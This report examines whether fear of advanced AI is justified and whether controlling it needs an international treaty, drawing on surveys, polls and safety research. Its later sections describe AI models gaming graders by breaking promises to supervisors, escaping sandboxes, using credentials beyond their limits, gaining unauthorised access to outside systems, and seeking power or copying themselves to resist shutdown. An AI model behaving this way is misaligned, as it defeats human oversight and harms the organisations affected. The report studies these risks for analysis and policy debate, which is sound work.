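# Whether fear of advanced AI is justified and whether controlling it needs international agreement

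## The question and the terms it uses

Advanced AI means AI at least as capable as the strongest current models, including systems that nobody has built yet. Since 2023, many scientists and the heads of several AI companies have warned that such systems could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Some of them conclude that only an agreement between governments can keep the technology under control. Others think the fear is exaggerated, or that it is justified but an international agreement is the wrong remedy. This report treats the two questions separately, because fear of advanced AI could be justified even if controlling it did not require an international agreement.

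As of December 2026, AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, as Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, noted in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

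Superintelligence is a narrower term for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, describes the change as only partly carried out. An American official who uses the term may therefore mean existing AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

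### The argument in steps

The case for an international agreement has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some fear of advanced AI is warranted. There is a real chance that it does enormous harm, because people misuse it or because they lose control of it, which means that they can no longer correct or stop a system acting against their interests.
2. The danger crosses borders, and no single actor can remove it. A company that stops leaves the field to its competitors, and a country that stops leaves it to other countries.
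3. States will restrain themselves only if they can check on others. The usual word for such checking is verification.
4. Such checks are possible. Inspectors or instruments can catch a cheat in time to prevent breakout, in which a state leaves or secretly breaks an agreement and reaches a forbidden capability before others can respond.

Therefore control of advanced AI needs an international agreement, and perhaps an international body to run it.

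If the fourth premise is false and the other three are true, the world needs an agreement it cannot have. If all four are true, control requires an agreement, but it doesn't follow that the agreement is worth its drawbacks. The fullest statement of the whole argument is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, impose losses on industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They would accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. The argument therefore has an unlisted fifth premise, that the danger outweighs the drawbacks of the agreement,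 and a person can accept the other four premises but reject this one.

### Where the worry came from

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once people began building them, would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He said little about how this would happen. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. *Are AI existential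 risks real—and what should we do about them?* (Brookings, 2025) traces this line of thought from Good onwards.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much more intelligent than people could easily be dangerous. His best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from every other activity to make more clips. When people try to switch it off, it resists, because being switched off would mean fewer clips, and its greater intelligence lets it succeed. The harm comes from a badly chosen goal and enough ability, without any malice. To avoid this outcome, developers would have to get an AI system to pursue the aims they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. Also in 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that AI's long-term impact "depends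 on whether it can be controlled at all". These arguments were reasoned from first principles, and nobody then had a machine capable enough to test them on.

Two public statements in 2023 made the worry a political issue. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which 31,810 people have signed by the institute's count. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that week that the signatories had not said how anyone would verify the pause.

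A few days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that products already on the market would stay there and most AI research would continue. It suggested measuring a model's power by the total amount of computation used to train it. It also conceded that the safety rules and public institutions it wanted would take longer than six months to build.

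The laboratories did not pause. Amodei wanted a slowdown himself by 2026, but he still thought the original idea had made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is a weaker objection to the letter's requests for auditors, new regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power. That work did not depend on better models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories were still asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

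The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released the second statement, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei also signed, though none of the three had signed the call for a pause. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

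The sentence commits its signatories to the first premise but not to any particular remedy, which helps explain why so many rivals signed it. By November 2023, others had already proposed a remedy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium, with principles borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

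### How developers make a frontier model

Whether anyone could police such a treaty depends on how a model is made. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time. It first collects a huge amount of text, images and other data, mostly from the internet, and buys or rents AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. These chips are usually counted in units of one widely used type, Nvidia's H100. They sit in data centres, large buildings with the electricity and cooling they need.

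The model is a network of simple units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The weights start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, a program gives the model a piece of the data, compares the model's guess about what comes next with what does, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour by hand. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can tell from reading them why it made a particular choice, which is one reason for the fear in the first premise.

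Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At the lower rate, ten thousand H100s would need about nine days to perform that many operations. Sixteen H100s, which together cost around half a million dollars in 2025, would need about sixteen years.

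In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct proof. Many models also learn to work through a problem in written steps before answering, which takes more computation each time someone uses them. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line, making it an agent that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

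Developing a frontier model leaves the most physical traces at the beginning. Only a few firms can make the chips, a frontier training run needs thousands of them working together, and a data centre of that size draws power that outsiders can notice. After the run, little is left to see except a file containing the finished weights. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and whoever holds the file can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, nobody can recall it. Post-training needs less computation than pre-training, and running a model can occupy the same chips as training one, so outsiders who see a busy data centre cannot tell whether it is training a model or running one.

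Two techniques make even the early traces harder to detect. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which a thousand examples were enough to produce a highly capable model. In distributed training, developers spread a run over several sites. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given ability. Historically, it has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year, according to the figure Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a run that takes ten thousand chips today would take about 120 in four years.

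### Ban, pause, pacing and ordinary regulation

A ban forbids a particular kind of system. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 134,000 people have signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The prohibition would not stop companies from training better models that fall short of superintelligence.

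A pause is a halt to building more capable AI of any sort, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The 2023 letter asked for a fixed time. Scher and colleagues want a pause that lasts until conditions such as an alignment field with years of proven success and strong controls on misuse are met, and they accept that this could take decades. A pause that long differs from a permanent prohibition mainly in that it would end if the conditions were met.

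Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Ordinary regulation sets rules for how companies build and sell products, as governments do for medicines and aircraft, without controlling how fast capabilities grow. The two overlap in practice. Of the five principles for American legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), three are ordinary regulation (risk assessments, testing with audits, and evaluators stationed inside companies) and two are pacing measures (a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a general power to pace the frontier).

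These differences determine how much the argument depends on the third and fourth premises. A country can require audits at home and lose little if its rivals do not, but it loses a great deal if it halts its best laboratories, so it will want proof that its rivals have halted theirs too.

### Who disputes which premise

Critics now rarely deny the first premise outright, but they dispute its urgency. The Brookings commentary of July 2025 warned that building generally intelligent systems before solving alignment would be extremely risky, yet advised spending most effort on nearer harms. Its reason was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. That reason no longer holds. In September 2026, Amodei gave two grounds for slowing down, the first of which was AI's growing part in building its own successors. The second was an incident that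 July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked test environment and hacked into other companies, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is the usual argument for the second premise. Each laboratory gains by racing whatever the others do, though all might prefer to slow down together. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, applies the same reasoning to countries, which hesitate to regulate strictly for fear of falling behind. Amodei is more hopeful about what one firm can do. He thinks a careful company that also succeeds commercially leads its competitors to take the same precautions, because recruits and customers start to demand them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation and objects to letting the industry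 police itself, especially under the head of the company that is winning the race. Neither man rejects the premise entirely, and Amodei's own plan ends with coordination between governments.

The institute made an exception to the third premise in its 2023 answers, where it argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. If so, the leading country could pause briefly without monitoring the others. But this works only while the lead is longer than the pause, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead over China at about six months.

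The fourth premise divides people who agree on most of the rest. Scher and colleagues believe that tracking chips would have been technically sufficient in 2025, and that delay makes it less so. Amodei acknowledges that verification is difficult and wants coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". He also rejects the strongest form of the conclusion, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

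## What would make fear of AI justified

The argument's first premise is that some fear of advanced AI is warranted. Philosophers of emotion use "warranted" more narrowly than most people do, and distinguish it from two other ways a fear can be justified. People debating AI often conflate the three.

### Three standards for judging a fear

Fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimmer who is afraid of a nearby shark. If the shark is actually a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, the fear is not fitting, but it is still warranted, because everything the swimmer can see points to a real shark. A fear can also be fitting and warranted without being useful. Someone who panics in a burning house may ignore the firefighter's directions, run for the nearest door, and die because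 it leads to the only part of the house without an exit.

In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) defines the object of fear as a probability of harm to something a person values, where the harm is neither impossible nor certain. On that definition, fear of superintelligence is fitting if there is a real chance that it would kill or disempower people, even if it never does. Blatter describes an investor whose phone dies just after a broker says that the market has crashed. The money is already either lost or safe, so only the investor's ignorance makes the outcome uncertain, yet the fear seems reasonable. Some of the uncertainty about AI is similar, because it may already be settled whether today's alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, though nobody knows the answer. Since people cannot yet find out whether fear of AI is fitting, they have to ask whether their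 evidence warrants it.

Fear of AI can easily meet one of the standards and fail another. Someone who fears AI only because of a film has no good evidence, but could be right by luck. Someone who trusts the experts has a warranted fear even if the experts turn out to be wrong. A government with excellent reasons to fear a rival's AI could respond by building its own faster and with fewer checks, which would make everyone less safe. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, uses the warnings of leading scientists to argue for a worldwide prohibition. If the scientists were right about the danger but the prohibition failed, the fear would be fitting but not useful.

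The encyclopedia credits the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson with stressing that a fitting emotion can still be immoral or imprudent. They used the term "moralistic fallacy" for the mistake of treating the wrongness of feeling an emotion as evidence that the emotion is inaccurate, and Yao describes their paper as canonical. A similar mistake is common in arguments about AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown because China might gain from it. China's possible gain is a reason to think acting on the fear would be harmful, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous.

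Whether fear is justified also depends on which AI a person fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, caused an uproar in September 2026 with a post that gave a high estimate of the risk of extinction. In the same post, the British radio station Gaydio reported, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence and AI that builds a smarter version of itself.

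### How a small chance can justify a large concern

Fear of something unlikely can be reasonable if the harm would be large enough. People usually compare such risks by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing them all is an expected loss of 82 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. That figure averages a 99% chance that nobody dies with a 1% chance that everyone does, so it is not a forecast of how many people will die.

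Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, with a yearly risk of *r*, the chance of surviving the decade is (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *r* ≈ 1.05%. At that rate, the expected deaths in the first year would be some 86 million. The even spread is a simplification, since the system Hubinger fears does not exist yet and most of the risk would come after someone built it.

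Precautions can be valued the same way. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives on average, but that benefit would have to be weighed against the measure's downsides, including any medical advances it delayed.

Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic in return. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true, the expected gain is a thousand lives, so the victim should hand over the wallet. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more lives. Critics say warnings about extinction work the same way, because a guessed probability multiplied by a vast harm will outweigh any ordinary concern.

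The usual reply is that the probabilities at issue are not tiny. People buy insurance against risks of one in ten or one in a hundred, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The harm in the example is also limited, because it counts only people now alive. The objection is stronger against those who add all the future generations that extinction would prevent, because the harm they count is again enormous.

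A modest conclusion depends less on an exact figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* starts from a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving. It concludes only that this risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures. Halting the whole industry would need a stronger case. In either case, the strength of the reply to the mugging objection depends on the quality of the estimates behind it.

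### What AI researchers believe

Most discussions of expert opinion go back to an autumn 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

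| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of participants gave very high numbers. 68% of participants thought machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

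Because the response rate was low, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid participants, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence comes from participants who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no particular reason to seek out the survey, yet their median was also 5%. Nobody can know what the 17,000 who didn't respond think. But even if they all put the risk at zero, more than 1,500 published researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which refutes the claim that nobody who understands the technology is worried.

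The 5% estimate is doubtful because the survey answers contradict each other. The median estimate was 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the second risk includes the first. The 2022 survey produced the same contradiction. The wording of a question can change estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Dividing a 5% risk by a million reduces the expected loss from 410 million lives to 410, which would make the mugging objection a serious one.

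AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. Someone who really meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, and researchers who had thought longest about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The group also knows of only one experiment that has found an effect of this size. These are reasonable answers, but the true figure is still very uncertain.

Participants' other forecasts offer a partial test of their judgement. Together they gave AI even odds of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years (by about 2050). The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with Claude three years after the forecast. A miss this large suggests that researchers underestimated the pace of progress, although one early success does not refute a forecast of even odds. It is harder to tell whether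 they also misjudged the danger, because forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked against past outcomes as weather forecasts can.

In a 2025 survey cited by Brookings, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. That is more relevant to when danger might arrive than to how great it would be. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Grace and colleagues asked participants in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Opinion may well have moved since then, though the 2023 question was about optimism rather than policy.

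Selection can distort survey results far more than it seems to have distorted those of AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%.

### Personal estimates

The most widely seen estimates in 2026 came from individuals. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times. Hubinger publicly backed him, put the risk at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human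 extinction warning* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

The apparent agreement among these estimates is weak because researchers in this field read the same arguments and know one another's numbers, so several estimates of 10% are not independent. Axios notes that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The estimates also refer to different things. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Amodei's 25% was the chance that things go "really, really badly".

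*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which covers a wider sample, lists estimates ranging from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Most of these estimates must be badly wrong. But even at LeCun's upper limit, the expected loss would be 820,000 lives out of a world population of 8.2 billion.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) bases its figure on the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Such models learn from human writing, including plenty about this debate, so their answers probably echo human opinion and add little to it.

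### What the public believes

Polls consistently find that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but they measure different kinds of unease. The most careful recent poll is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by random sampling. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 points, which does not account for differences between people who answer polls and people who refuse. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can agree with that without giving anything up, so it is weak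 evidence of fear. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and Gallup (2026) also found that job losses were a top concern.

Two polls asked adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults surveyed by the polling firm YouGov said this was "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, a few days after Hubinger's post, the London firm Public First offered 2,064 adults a different scale. Of these, 17% called the outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A researcher who puts the chance at 5% could choose "moderate risk" in the second poll but not "likely" in the first, so the rise from 53% to a combined 63% may reflect the wording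 rather than growing alarm.

A person can coherently fear what the AI industry may build while using its current chatbots, because one person giving up a chatbot does not change the risk. The encyclopedia defines coherence as the fit between an emotion and a person's other beliefs. SmarterArticles calls it striking that so many people expect disaster and still use chatbots, which 85% of users in the YouGov poll called at least somewhat helpful.

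Widespread fear of AI does not make it dangerous. A review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains that something is fearsome when fear of it is correct, not merely when it frightens people. Polls are better evidence of what voters would support than of whether AI is dangerous. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue.

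### Whether the alarm is marketing

Some critics suspect that companies spread fear to make their products look powerful. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people took it for a blunder or calculated marketing. In the Public First poll, 26% thought such warnings from AI leaders were marketing, while about half thought the leaders believed what they said.

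The charge deserves some weight, because a company gains when investors believe its technology could transform the world. But this incentive explains only part of the evidence. Hinton was already giving estimates of 10% to 20% before that September. In the 2023 survey, university and industry researchers both gave median estimates of at least 5%. Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence was also unlikely to reassure investors, and it prompted calls for regulation. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited his comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

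Money can also bias people who say the risk is low. LeCun, who gave the lowest estimate on the list, worked for Meta. Brookings, which published the 2025 commentary calling general intelligence remote, discloses Meta as a donor. None of this shows that either was insincere or mistaken. A financial interest is a reason to give less weight to an estimate offered without an argument, whether the estimate is high or low. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss an argument, because outsiders can examine the reasoning and experiments themselves.

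## How people could lose control of advanced AI

Most high estimates of AI risk rest on an argument about loss of control, not deliberate misuse. Developers can train an AI system to behave in certain ways, but they cannot write aims directly into it, so it may learn aims they did not intend. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and impossible to pursue after a shutdown, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A capable enough system could do both faster than people could correct it.

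In this literature, an aim is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and a belief is information that the system acts on. Neither word implies that the system is conscious.

### How a model can learn the wrong aim

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader rewards a model based only on its behaviour. Two models that behave alike for different reasons therefore get the same reward.

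*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two older examples of programs that learned the wrong rule. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, the program ran past it. Another program, trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. In both cases the wrong rule worked during training, so more training of the same kind would not have removed it.

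A language model can learn a subtler wrong rule, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves differently from a well-aligned one only when it has some evidence that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

The team created that situation artificially by generating thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task and compared the results. If the model breaks its word more often when it believes the grader rewards task completion, it is following the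 grader's preference over the leaders'. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. The models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whose preference a model was following.

The main experiment used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In the test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but it has to break that promise to complete a coding task. Each percentage comes from about 300 trials.

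| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards task completion | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded. The team found a similar upward trend in the average of 14 coding evaluations on trivial matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, extra training in cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

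These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released product behaves. The team also limits its claims to the kinds of coding task it tested. In the early version, both sets of documents had the side effect of reducing promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than a transcript in which a model mentions its grader, because the researchers changed a belief and measured the effect. It supports the claim that training can produce an unintended aim, although trying to please a grader is very different from seeking power.

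Developers do add safety training, and some of it works well beyond the cases it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores without improving results in separate audits. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in an update for the Anthropic team that studies the computations inside models (*Interpretability team priorities update*), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only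 in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible because some safety training carries over to new situations and some doesn't. At present, developers mostly find out which by testing the model after training, and that is workable as long as mistakes do little harm.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an AI with the wrong aim would get far enough to cause a disaster. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and are still tools that people control, and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They answer the paper-clip story largely on commercial grounds, arguing that a company will make a system prove itself on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones, and that a machine that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

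This is a good reply to worries about systems that misunderstand what people want, but it works less well against a system that understands and has a different aim. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that such a system would have a reason to behave well in testing, because good behaviour would get it deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models can deceive, but treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Research on alignment training partly supports this view but does not yet show that the fixes are dependable.

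### Why a wrong aim could lead to a search for power

The reasoning behind Bostrom's paper-clip machine also applies to more ordinary aims. A system told to raise a company's profits over ten years could do more with extra computing power, more money and some influence over officials. A system told to prove theorems would find most of the same things useful. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on the hypothesis that agents able to plan well enough will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any aim.

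He contrasts this danger with ordinary accidents. A capable system with the wrong aim would work against the people trying to correct it, whereas radioactive contamination is only difficult to clean up.

Carlsmith thinks people could lose out to many competing AI systems without any single one taking over the world, much as chimpanzees have lost out to humans although no one person rules the planet. He also sees weaknesses in this comparison. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and chimpanzees had no part in designing humans, whereas people will shape the systems they build.

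One objection is that the hypothesis holds only for some aims. A system that aims only to finish this afternoon's task gains nothing from a plan that would take years. Carlsmith largely agrees. He describes deception in order to be deployed as "a fairly specific behavior" that requires, among other things, a system concerned with what happens after its deployment. If developers could build useful systems with only short-term aims, this step of the argument would be much weaker. But long projects are among the things customers most want AI agents to do.

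Narayanan and Kapoor also object that intelligence is not the same as power, because what a system can do depends on what people connect it to. They want developers and businesses to borrow methods from cybersecurity and industrial safety, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. On this view, a system with the wrong aim but few permissions is a faulty product. The reply is that restrictions also make a system less useful, so businesses have a reason to loosen them, and one careless business may be enough to cause a loss of control. Carlsmith expects companies and governments to vary widely in how careful they are.

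Until recently there were almost no cases to test this step against. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found good evidence that AI systems learn unintended aims, but no public example of a system seeking power because of one. The incidents of 2026 come closer, the best known being the escape by OpenAI's agents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests had been set up wrongly and the connection was live.

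Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The false instructions make these cases hard to interpret, because a model that mistook real computers for practice targets was arguably doing what it was asked. The cases are clearer evidence of poor containment than of a wish for power. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

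Anthropic has also tested this tendency on purpose, using a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. In November 2026, it reported the results of putting Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but it has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the new model was less prone to escape. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*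 (Help Net Security, 2026).

The fall from 39% to 3.1% supports the view that misbehaviour is an engineering problem, since the newer model is more capable yet crosses the boundary far less often. But Anthropic designed the test scenarios to make crossing possible, so these rates don't show how often the models cross it in daily use. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

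### Whether people could correct it in time

A system that seeks power will not necessarily get it. Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice what a system is doing and stop it, and he expects many corrections to be easy. A laboratory that notices its model has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the model down. But if a model has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, removing it could be very hard.

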